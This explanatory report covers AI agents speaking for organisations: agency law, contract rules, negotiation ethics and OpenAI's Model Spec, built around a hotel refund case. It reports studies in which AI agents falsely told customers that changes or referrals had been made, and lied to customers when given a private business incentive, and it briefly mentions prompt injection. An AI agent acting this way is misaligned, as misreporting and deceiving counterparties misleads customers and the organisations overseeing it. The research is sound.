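# How an AI agent should behave when it speaks for an organisation to outsiders

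## Who is speaking, for whom, and what can go wrong

An AI agent that speaks for an organisation is software that deals with outsiders in the organisation's name. It answers customers, sells, settles complaints, writes to job applicants or negotiates with suppliers. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to compose its own replies. Employees used to do most of this work, and the rules about what a representative may say developed with them in mind. Replacing them with a language model raises four practical questions: whether the agent must say that it is an AI, what it may promise, when it may apologise or admit fault, and what it owes an outsider whose interests conflict with the organisation's.

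AI agents already commonly speak for companies in some industries. Airbnb, the home-rental platform, introduced an automated agent for guests and hosts in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. By the first quarter of 2026, it resolved over 40% of customer issues without a human, up from about a third a quarter earlier, according to CXM's *Airbnb Claims “Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel”*. These figures are for investors and don't show how many guests got what the company owed them. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer-service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that their spending on AI had risen by 38%, while their overall budgets had risen by 2%.

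### Three parties

The AI agent speaks in the name of an organisation, a company or public body that lawyers call the principal. The counterparty is the outsider the agent talks to, who may be a customer, a supplier, a job applicant or someone else's AI agent.

Most people know language models as assistants that serve the person typing, for example by planning a trip or mending a spreadsheet. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that helping whoever is in the conversation becomes the wrong aim once the agent represents somebody else. In their example, a seller asks $15,000 for a used car and privately tells her agent that she will not take less than $12,000. That lower figure is her reservation price, the worst price she would still accept before walking away. In the sample exchange, the agent helps the buyer at the seller's expense. It reveals the reservation price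 when the buyer asks for it, then agrees to $11,500 after one ultimatum and tells the buyer that the seller seems keen to be done.

Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind, and all the failures in the car sale are failures to serve the seller. But an agent also has duties to the buyer. It may keep the seller's minimum price private, but it may not lie about the mileage. It is harder to say how far its duty to the buyer goes beyond not lying.

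A hotel's agent also differs from the car seller's because the hotel is mostly absent. The seller can brief her agent and answer its questions during the sale, but the hotel takes part only through its records and instructions that someone may have written months before. The usual technical vocabulary makes this easy to miss. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents as systems that carry out tasks on the user's behalf, and in a hotel's chat window the user is the guest.

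### What the agent can say and what it can do

The same guide divides an agent into a model, instructions and tools. The model writes, and the instructions are text in which the organisation sets out the agent's role and its policies. Tools are functions in other software that the model can call. Data tools fetch information, and action tools change something, for instance by updating a record, sending an email or starting a refund.

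Suppose a guest writes that her room was cold. The model produces a request to look up her booking, and ordinary software runs the look-up and returns the record as text. The model then either makes another request, perhaps for the maintenance log, or replies to the guest. OpenAI's *Building agents* does not call a system an "agent" if it only answers questions. For this subject, it is more useful to define an agent as any system built on a language model that talks or acts for someone, because a guest can rely on a wrong answer about refunds whether or not the system can move money.

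The hotel can put a spending limit in the model's instructions or in the payment tool. If it writes "refund no more than $100" in the instructions, the limit holds as long as the model follows them. If it builds the limit into the payment tool, no larger payment can go out. But the tool doesn't control what the model writes in the chat, so the model could still write "I have refunded you $240."

Many organisations let AI agents look up information but not act on it. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a survey of 60 senior technology executives at large American firms, in which every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms confined AI agents to looking things up. The sample is small, and the survey covered businesses that deal in goods, so hotels may differ. Vendors are promoting agents that do more. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model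 Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes customer-service agents that look up orders, process refunds and update records without a human. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS added three more capabilities to that product line on 30 November 2026.

Restricting an agent to looking things up protects the organisation's money, but does little to stop the agent from making promises. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, measured how often models misreport what they have done. They tested 19 current models in simulated company systems, on 41 tasks, three times each. A gateway blocked every change to the systems, and in most tasks it returned a message stating plainly that nothing had changed. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim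 about an action or a record, and every model made at least one. Typically the model told a customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. In one task the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and inform the clinic; in 10 of 57 runs it told the clinic that it had made the correction. Real systems refuse changes far less often, so the rate will not carry over to live use. But false reports will probably still be hard to detect, since those in the study could be identified only from the log of tool calls.

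Handover means passing the conversation to a human who has the authority the agent lacks. OpenAI recommends it after repeated failures and for high-risk actions such as large refunds. Like the agent's other actions, handover requires a tool, but an agent without one can still write that it has referred the matter to a manager. Sadon and colleagues tested this in tasks where a customer demanded a large refund and a wrong reply falsely claimed a referral.

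### A night without heating

An invented case raises all four questions. A guest spends a night in a hotel room with no heating. In the morning she uses the chat on the hotel's website to ask for $240 back. An AI agent answers, and it is allowed to refund up to $100. She asks whether she is talking to a person and whether the hotel was at fault. She does not know that a member of staff recorded the heating fault the day before, in a log that the agent can read.

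Disclosure means telling the guest that she is dealing with an AI. An agent can do this unprompted or wait until someone asks, and here she has asked. A straight answer lets her judge how much the sympathy in the chat means to her and whether to insist on somebody with more power. In a survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner (2026), 87% said companies using generative AI in customer service must offer a way to reach a human. From 1 January 2027, California businesses must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). An honest answer may make the guest less friendly and take up some of an employee's time. But if the agent says "Yes, I'm Anna from reception" and the guest finds out, she has reason to doubt the rest of the conversation, including the parts that were true.

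By demanding $240, the guest is asking for a commitment, meaning a statement that the counterparty may reasonably take as binding the organisation, such as a price, a refund or a deadline. The agent's actual authority, which is what the hotel has permitted, stops at $100. Its apparent authority is what the guest reasonably believes the hotel permits because of something the hotel said or did, such as inviting complaints through its own chat window. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the older name, ostensible authority, and also bases it on the principal's words or conduct. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says appearances count because outsiders could not trust a representative whose principal kept the gains and refused liability for the harm. The guest cannot see the $100 limit, so if the agent writes that she will get $240, she may drop her complaint or spend the money. The hotel must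 then pay more than it meant to or go back on a written statement. Air Canada tried to go back on its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable in 2024.

Refusing also carries a risk, because the agent's limit is not the most the hotel would pay. Suppose the manager would pay $180 rather than lose the guest or fight a card dispute. The agent can truthfully say "I can approve $100", but it would be false to say "$100 is the most the hotel will pay". A guest who believes the false statement settles for $80 less than she could have had.

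An agent may also offer compensation too soon. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride services, in which customers revealed their stories gradually. One model, Qwen3-32B, made its first offer of compensation on the first turn in 92% of cases, when the customer had told less than a fifth of the story. On the hotel complaints, its average offer was more than four times that of another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The simulations left out companies' full policy manuals, so they don't show how well agents would keep to a $100 cap. They do suggest that if a hotel leaves the amount open, how much it pays will depend partly on which model it chooses.

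"I am sorry you had such a cold night" expresses sympathy, while "We knew about the heating and gave you the room anyway" admits fault. The two replies sound alike but have different consequences. The guest may want the admission more than the money, and it would help her in a dispute, so the hotel has a reason to be cautious. A better reason is that the log entry doesn't settle whether staff knew about the fault when they gave her the room. Somebody reported it, but reception may never have seen the report, or an engineer may have believed the repair was finished. An agent eager to please could admit more than the record supports, while an agent ordered never to admit anything could leave her thinking she had been unlucky.

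That leaves the log, which strengthens her claim and which she has no reason to ask about. The agent could mention it, keep quiet, or deny that anyone knew. It could also write that heating systems sometimes fail without warning, which is true but would mislead her. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports the nearest test, which placed agents between a customer and the company deploying them. It first used a neutral question to confirm that the model could correctly state what the company owed the customer. It then gave the agent a private business reason to prefer the other outcome, but did not tell it to lie. Across 18 models, agents made false claims in about a quarter of the conversations where the company did owe something. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so more than half the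 time. The customers were simulated, and the judge counted a lie only where it could quote a false statement, so an agent that read the hotel's log and said nothing about it could pass.

Rules about the money are comparatively easy to write. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight for an online retailer's refund agent, including to refund exactly the authorised amount, escalate when the customer is not eligible, and assert only what the agent has observed. A hotel that adopted them would have fairly good control over how its agent handles the $240, but it would still have to decide whether the agent should identify itself as an AI, whether it may apologise, and whether it should mention a fault report the guest doesn't know about.

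### What each kind of evidence can settle

Legal and ethical theory helps determine who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, and what a representative may withhold. Lawyers and philosophers developed this theory for human representatives, so each step of the reasoning needs checking again when the representative is a program. A ruling shows how one court or tribunal decided one set of facts, and a small-claims decision may persuade other courts but does not bind them. Statutes set minimum duties where they apply. A specification that a developer publishes for its models, as OpenAI does, is good evidence of how the developer intends them to behave, but whether they do so has to be established by observing them.

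Experiments on people can establish whether disclosure or an apology changes trust, purchases or the willingness to settle, but they often involve small stakes and last only a few minutes, and they cannot establish what the hotel owes its guest. Tests of agents yield failure rates for particular models under particular instructions, and the models change within months. Sadon and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to other prompts, or to set-ups in which a person approves each action. Ng and colleagues had no human staff to compare with, so we cannot tell whether their agents did worse than people would have. Records of deployed agents involve real customers and real money, but companies choose much of what they publish about them, and the failures that become public are mostly those that somebody noticed and complained about.

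## What the law of agency and the ethics of negotiation say

The law of agency determines when one person's words bind another. The standard US summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Courts often follow it, though no legislature enacted it. It describes a relationship between two persons, in which a principal agrees that a legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent consents. Because these rules grew out of disputes about human representatives, the easiest example to start with is a human clerk in the hotel's chat. Her limit is $100, but she promises the guest $240, and the hotel refuses to pay.

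### A clerk with a $100 limit

A legal agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to do what she is doing. A clerk who knows about the $100 limit cannot reasonably believe that the hotel wants her to give a $240 refund. Limits are often vaguer than this, though, because authority also covers the steps a task requires. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an owner who asks for a car's brakes to be repaired need not approve each turn of the wrench, but the request would hardly cover opening a laboratory to develop new brakes. If the hotel had told its clerk only to "put things right for the guest", the $240 refund might well have been within her authority. Organisations can give AI agents equally loose instructions, and *AI Agents and the Law* notes that computer scientists and lawyers both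 recognise the problem of under-specified tasks.

Apparent authority depends on the guest's belief, not on the clerk's, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out. But *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. A stranger in the lobby who promises a refund therefore does not bind the hotel. A clerk at a desk marked "Guest complaints" can bind it, because the hotel put up the sign. A chat window on the hotel's own website is the same kind of sign, because the hotel put it there too.

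An agent can also keep apparent authority after an organisation withdraws its permission, if the organisation doesn't tell outsiders. Rasmusen (2004) gives the case of a head office that tells a customer its sales manager may sell flour, then withdraws the permission without telling the customer. The manager still has apparent authority. Similarly, if a hotel has approved $250 refunds through its chat all winter and lowers the limit overnight, a returning guest has no reason to expect less. Apparent authority ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe in it, so the hotel can end it by telling guests about the new limit. A line above the chat box could read "This assistant can approve refunds up to $100. A manager decides on larger ones." A guest who had read that would struggle to rely on a promise of $240. The same notice deep in the terms of service would protect the hotel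 much less, since few guests would see it.

Ratification can bind the hotel even if the clerk had neither kind of authority. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes a definition of ratification in which a principal affirms an earlier act, which then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. If the manager reads the transcript the next morning and writes "Your $240 is on its way", the hotel owes $240. An automatic receipt repeating the clerk's figure would be much weaker evidence of ratification, which generally requires knowledge of the material facts. The hotel also cannot ratify only part of a bargain. If the guest agreed to drop a card dispute in return for $240, the hotel cannot hold her to that promise and pay only $100. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) connects rules of this kind to what the outsider knows about the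 arrangement between principal and agent, which is usually far less than they know themselves.

If the clerk had no authority and the hotel ratified nothing, the guest might still be able to get compensation from the clerk herself. Ham, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, explains that a person who claims to make a contract on somebody else's behalf implicitly guarantees that she has the authority to do so, even if she is honestly mistaken. Woodward, in *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, adds an exception for a representative who in good faith discloses all the facts about her authority and lets the other side judge whether she has it.

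An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so its warranty is worthless to a guest. If the guest could rely only on agency law, replacing the clerk with software would leave her worse off. Woodward's exception still works as a rule of conduct for the agent. If it says, "I can approve $100 now. I can ask a manager about the other $140, and the manager may say no," the guest knows enough to decide whether to wait.

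### Software as its user's tool

The Restatement does not count a program as a legal agent. Its definition requires two persons, and a program is not a legal person and cannot give legal consent. A comment to section 1.04 treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites that comment to support what it calls an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law.

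According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed, or that the agent exceeded its limits. With an AI agent, the first argument is correct by definition, but it does not help the hotel, because contract law treats what the software does as the hotel's own act.

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state legislatures. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with an individual or another program even if nobody knew about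 the terms. The official comment answers the objection that a contract needs somebody's intention by finding that intention in how people program and use the machine. Another comment calls the electronic agent a tool and holds that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

The drafters had simple systems in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when stocks run low. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

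Even under the Act, ordinary contract law determines whether a promise is enforceable, and in the United States a promise made purely out of goodwill often isn't. The guest's position is stronger if she gave something up in exchange for the $240, such as her complaint, or spent the money in reliance on the promise. A wrong statement about the hotel's existing refund policy may instead be negligent misrepresentation, the basis of the ruling against Air Canada.

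Section 10 protects individuals from their own errors. A guest who types 30 rooms when she means 3 can escape the booking if the electronic agent gave her no chance to catch the error. She must also report it promptly and return anything she received, without having benefited from it. The hotel has no matching right when its software makes the error. It must rely on any agreed security procedure or the general law of mistake.

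The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached much the same position a quarter of a century later in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it. The guide published with the text describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person remains responsible for the action even if the result is surprising. Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law merely by pointing to its software. The hotel may still have a claim against the company that sold it the system, but that does not affect the guest.

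If the AI agent is treated as a tool, the guest is in a stronger position than she would be with a human clerk, because the $100 limit protects the hotel less. With a clerk, the guest has to show that the hotel's conduct led her to believe the clerk had authority. With a tool, the message is already the hotel's own and the limit is only an internal instruction, so the hotel would have to argue that it made a mistake the guest should have noticed.

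Some scholars would nevertheless apply agency law to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents*, which uses agency law only as an analytical tool, surveys the debate. Chopra and White suggest that AI agents could be "constructive agents". Bellia objects that the resulting relationship would not be recognisable as one between principal and agent, and Bayern thinks that agency law "needlessly complicates" the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms. The article suggests a compromise in which the case for applying agency doctrine grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

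That compromise disadvantages outsiders. Under agency doctrine, organisations could again argue that the agent exceeded its authority, and this defence would be strongest for those that gave their software the most freedom. The guest sees the same chat window however much freedom the software has, so it is hard to see why her refund should depend on a design choice she cannot inspect.

### A price nobody could believe

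A customer still can't hold an organisation to everything its AI agent writes. Suppose a hotel's agent offers a $200 room for $1. If the agent were a clerk, apparent authority would fail, because no reasonable guest would believe that the hotel had agreed to that price. Under the tool theory, the law of mistake gives the same result. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers misquoted a price, and the judge found that the buyer could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention.

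Article 8 of the UNCITRAL text, which states may leave out, adapts this idea to software. The other party may not rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The $1 room probably meets both conditions, while the $240 refund probably meets neither. A hotel that lets a language model discuss refunds should expect it to offer a large one sooner or later, and a guest who has spent a night without heating has no reason to think the offer is a mistake.

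Between those cases, the answer depends on the setting and the customer's behaviour. A $60 rate for a $200 room could be a glitch in August but a promotion in February. A customer who pastes in a command telling the model to agree to everything can hardly claim to have believed in the price, since they know how it came about. Businesses that want more certainty can settle these questions by contract, because the parties' agreement overrides article 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

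An extreme price can stand, however, when no human looks at it. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fed outside market prices into its exchange. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, for the rare occasions when it found too few orders to work from. In 13 trades it sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and the majority held that it had no right to do so.

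Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 could not profit from the mistake. No person on either side had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. It found that he had not.

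The majority tied this test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what they were programmed to do. The test fits a language model badly. B2C2's programmer chose the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why, but nobody at the hotel chose $1. *Algorithmic Contracts* describes the dissent by Judge Mance, who would have asked what would be obvious to a reasonable person. A court can still ask that when nobody wrote the offer in advance. A guest using a hotel's chat also usually reads the price before accepting it, so a court can ask what she knew. If she sends an AI agent of her own, the court again has to decide whose knowledge to examine. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind in such cases but left the matter to judges.

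### Loyalty to one side, truthfulness to the other

The Restatement requires a legal agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, keep the principal's information confidential, and follow the principal's lawful instructions. The agent owes no matching duty of loyalty to the outsider. A sales clerk who told a buyer the hotel's minimum price without permission would wrong the hotel. But the clerk would have no duty to obey an instruction to commit fraud, because the duty covers only lawful instructions.

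The most developed guidance on what a representative owes the other side is the rule for American lawyers, who negotiate on other people's behalf for a living. It does not govern hotels, but it sets out the relevant distinctions in some detail. The Practising Law Institute's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1(a), which forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to outsiders about the law or about a material fact, meaning one that matters to the deal. Todd, in a column for the District of Columbia Bar, describes the second half of the rule, which requires lawyers to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it.

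According to the comments on the Minnesota Court Rules' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent. But a partly true but misleading statement can be a misrepresentation, as can an omission that amounts to a false statement. A lawyer also misrepresents by affirming someone else's statement while knowing it is false.

These distinctions classify most of what the hotel's agent might say about the heating log. If it discusses only the refund and doesn't mention the log, it stays within the lawyers' rule. If it writes that heating systems sometimes fail without warning, it has chosen to speak about the cause and given the guest a false idea of it. If the guest writes "I suppose nobody could have known" and it answers "Exactly", it has affirmed a statement that the log contradicts.

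The permission to stay silent applies less well to an AI agent than the ban on misleading does. A lawyer's opponent often has a lawyer too, and litigation gives both sides ways to demand documents. The guest can only ask questions in a chat window, and she does not know that the log exists. A hotel that wants to treat her fairly would have its agent answer truthfully when she asks whether anyone has reported a fault, or say that it cannot discuss the matter and pass her to someone who can.

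The exception that matters most for bargaining is in Comment 2 to the rule. By convention, people do not ordinarily take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. Todd concludes that the rule "permits a degree of guile". The exception does not cover hard facts. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) reports an ethics committee's example of a material misstatement, in which a lawyer gives a false cost for something that will cost $20 per employee. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* likewise contrasts a settlement position with a "specific, verifiable false claim".

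### The defence of bluffing

The lawyers' exception rests on a convention whose best-known moral defence is Albert Carr's "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. Carr compared business to poker. Nobody calls a poker player a liar for betting heavily on a weak hand, because everyone at the table knows that players do this. In a passage reproduced in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he wrote that business likewise "has the impersonal character of a game", with its own ethics. Carr did not defend every falsehood, and the course slides *Business Bluffing and the Business of Ethics* list avoiding malicious lies among the standards of the game.

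*Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a philosophy course outline, separates Carr's observation about how businesspeople behave from his claim about what is right. Carr may well have been correct that most executives bluffed and thought it acceptable, and that those who refused were at a disadvantage. But the conclusion that bluffing is permissible requires a further premise, which has to be something like consent, meaning that the other players know the rules and have chosen to play.

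Theology of Work makes the same point when it traces the appeal of bluffing to the assumption that "everyone knows the rules of the game". That assumption is reasonable for a corporate travel buyer who negotiates room rates every week, but much less so for the guest with the cold room, who wants her money back and has not agreed to play a game.

The defence also doesn't explain well why anyone would bluff. Stating a false minimum gains the seller nothing if the buyer knows that stated minimums mean nothing. When it does gain something, that is because some buyers believe it, and those buyers don't know the rule that is supposed to excuse the lie. A defender can correctly reply that even a bluff the buyer doesn't believe shows reluctance to lower the price, but a seller can show reluctance without saying anything false.

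Carr had no reason to consider AI agents. Poker players expect each other to bluff, but people do not yet have a settled expectation about whether a company's software will. They are used to computers that display fixed prices and real limits, so a buyer may take "the minimum is $110" from a program as a report of a setting, but hear the same words from a salesman as an opening position. As long as that is so, an organisation cannot rely on the convention that negotiators bluff when it uses an AI agent, unless it first tells the other side that the convention applies.

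### Forty room-nights

Suppose a company wants 20 hotel rooms for two nights. The hotel would accept as little as $90 per room per night, and the company would pay up to $120, but neither knows the other's figure. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Together they would gain $30 on each of the 40 room-nights, or $1,200, and they are negotiating over how to divide it.

The hotel's AI agent can ask about dates and breakfast, make an offer and wait, without revealing that the hotel would accept $90. This is honest, and a human employee's duty of confidentiality would require it. Silence becomes a problem only when the buyer has said something false and is waiting for a correction. If she writes "So $110 is the lowest you can do?" and the agent replies "Shall I reserve the rooms at $110?", it has effectively said yes.

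The agent can refuse to answer by saying, "I don't discuss our minimum rates." This is honest too, but it works only if the agent always refuses. If it confirms its minimum when the buyer guesses right but declines to comment when she guesses too high, she can infer from a refusal that the minimum is lower.

"We would like $115" is true, since the hotel would like $115. Saying it may well raise the final price. But the buyer learns only what the hotel hopes for, and she can still answer "We would like $95."

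"We cannot go below $110" is false. If the buyer believes it, she thinks the two sides are bargaining between $110 and $120, when the real range starts at $90. If they split the difference, she pays $115 instead of $105, or $400 more over the 40 room-nights. The lie can also hurt the hotel. If the buyer's limit had been $105, she would have walked away from a deal worth $600 to the two sides combined.

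A lawyer could probably say "we cannot go below $110" without breaching Model Rule 4.1, because it concerns what the client would accept. The exception would not cover adding "our costs are $108 a room" if the lawyer knew that was untrue. A simpler rule is better for an AI agent: it may withhold the minimum but may not state a false one. The hotel loses little, since it can still open high and concede slowly. It also avoids having to teach a language model which falsehoods the other side will recognise as conventional, a judgement that experienced negotiators get wrong.

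The hotel could make "I cannot go below $110" true by setting the agent's own limit at $110 and letting only a manager go down to $90. To be honest as well as accurate, the agent would need to add, "A manager could consider a lower offer." Otherwise the buyer will mistake the agent's limit for the hotel's, especially if the agent says "we" instead of "I". This is the kind of half-truth that the Minnesota comments describe.

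### When the representative has nothing to lose

Much of the law and ethics of representation relies on penalties for the person who speaks. A clerk who exceeds her authority can be held personally liable, and a lawyer who lies can lose the right to practise. AI agents face neither risk. Kolt (2026) warns in the published version of *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

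The organisation's liability can replace the clerk's as a source of compensation, but it can deter only by influencing the people who choose the model, write its instructions and set its limits. They need to find out what the agent has been saying, and they can't rely on complaints to do so. A buyer who paid $115 because she wrongly believed the minimum was $110 doesn't know that anything went wrong. The hotel would have to compare transcripts with its own records, including the minimum prices that only it knows.

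An employee's conscience is harder to replace. A clerk whose manager tells her to lie about the lowest price the company will accept may refuse, or say it so half-heartedly that the buyer keeps pushing. Developers try to train something comparable into their models, and OpenAI's published specification includes a rule against lying. The results vary a good deal between models, as the test of agents with a private business reason to mislead customers showed. An organisation that relies on a model's honesty should therefore check it again whenever the vendor changes the model.

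The lawyers' rule also depends on what a person knows. It forbids only *knowing* falsehoods, and the State Bar of Arizona stresses that negligence is not enough to break it. If a hotel manager writes "tell buyers we cannot go below $110" into the instructions when the hotel can go lower, somebody knows the statement is false. If the model makes up the $110 minimum by itself, perhaps nobody knows, and then nobody has broken the rule. A standard of reasonable care suits this case better. The hotel may not have intended the falsehood, but it put an agent in charge of prices and could have tested whether the agent invents them.

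Reputation still discourages bluffing, but the reputation at stake is the hotel's. Human salespeople bluff inconsistently and over the phone, so their bluffs leave no record. An AI agent instructed to quote a false minimum does so in every negotiation and leaves a written record each time. At $400 a group, the bluff would bring the hotel $120,000 a year from 300 groups, which is a real temptation. But corporate travel buyers talk to one another, and only one needs to hold out and get $95 for the rest to learn that the $110 minimum was false.

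## What OpenAI's published specification tells its models

Unlike a hotel clerk, who brings her own sense of what she may say to a guest, a language model has to get one from the company that trains it and from whatever the hotel adds. The *Model Spec* (2025) is a long set of instructions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes and trains its models to follow. Many of the instructions come with sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. Businesses build customer-service agents on the same models, so the Spec covers much of what an agent should do about the cold room when the hotel has given no instructions.

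The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its released models do not yet fully match this description. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests that measure how closely the models follow the Spec. Other developers write their own rules, so this section does not show how Anthropic or Google wants its models to behave.

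The wording and examples below come from the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec in December 2025, mainly for teenage users, and again in August 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, which could matter when a guest writes "I suppose nobody could have known". The notes list no change to the ranking of instructions or to the rule against lying.

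### Where the outsider ranks

OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank second. Instructions from the developer, the business that builds on the model, rank third, and those from the user, the person who talks to it, rank fourth. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. In the hotel's chat, the hotel is the developer and the guest is the user.

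The Spec's own rules also have ranks, which determine who can override them. A user-level rule is a default that holds until the developer or the user explicitly overrides it. The hotel can therefore cancel any user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and the guest cannot restore it.

The guest can still make requests as a user, and the model should follow them wherever the hotel's instructions leave room. For example, she can ask it to explain the refund policy in plain words or in Spanish. Some root rules also protect her against the hotel. The model may not help with illegal conduct, give out other people's private information, or treat her worse because of her race or religion.

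These protections still allow the hotel to be quite unhelpful. OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That argument applies better to a shopper choosing between two websites than to this guest, who has already paid for the room and can't take her complaint to a rival hotel. A business also won't lose customers over a restriction they never find out about. OpenAI adds that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products, but she can't get her $240 refunded there.

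If she sends an email instead, the hotel's agent reads her words through a mailbox tool, and text that arrives through a tool or inside quotation marks has no authority. The model should treat any instructions in it as information. This is mainly a security measure, since otherwise anybody could take control of an agent by hiding a command in an invoice or a web page.

In one example, a shop called Acme tells its agent that it may not provide free shipping. Acme also passes on the customer's communication preferences in quotation marks and permits the agent to use them only for style. The customer has asked for a thank-you at the end of every reply and for any shipping discount he requests. In the compliant reply, the agent refuses free shipping and then thanks him for shopping at Acme.

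The agent shouldn't ignore an outsider just because the outsider has no authority over it. OpenAI wants the model to follow instructions from a tool when they are low-risk and clearly what its principal would want, and to check first when they could have serious side effects. A guest who emails to ask for a reply in Spanish should get one, but only because the hotel presumably wants guests to understand its replies.

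A guest who makes the same complaint by chat and by email therefore ranks differently in each case. A supplier's AI agent could have either rank, depending on how engineers connected the two systems. The ranking determines only whose *instructions* count, and the rule against lying covers third parties as well as users, so the difference matters less than it may seem.

The ranking partly solves the problem in the used-car sale that Li and Shi describe. If the seller's agent receives the buyer's messages as quoted text, the buyer's request for the lowest price has no authority, and the agent should protect the seller's $12,000 minimum as private information. If the buyer types into a chat window that the seller has set up, the buyer is the user, and under the Spec the model should generally help users. The minimum is still private, but the seller would be wise to write down what the agent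 may concede.

### When the agent may stay silent and when it may lie

Under the rule "Do not lie", the model should by default not mislead the user, the developer or third parties. The rule covers false statements and deliberate silence about anything that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". The part about silence mentions only the user, so read literally, it would by default bar the model from hiding the heating log from the guest in the chat but not from a supplier writing by email. OpenAI may not have intended this difference.

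In the guest's case, this is stricter than the American lawyers' rule, which would let a representative discuss the refund without mentioning the log. But a root rule forbids the model to reveal privileged information, including private content that the developer has given it through files or connected systems. If nobody has marked the content as private or shareable, the model should lean towards treating it as confidential. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service employee who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't show it to customers.

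Unlike a training manual, a maintenance log records a fact about the guest's own room, which bears on what the hotel owes her. But the hotel supplied the log through a connected system and never said that guests could see it. An agent could find support in the Spec for either mentioning the entry or keeping quiet, so a hotel that cares which it does should write an instruction about it.

The Spec is much clearer that a model may not lie to protect information it merely assumes to be confidential. If the guest asks whether anyone had reported the heating, the agent may tell her or decline to discuss it, but it may not falsely say that nobody had.

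This changes once someone explicitly marks the information as confidential. OpenAI then ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing the secret.

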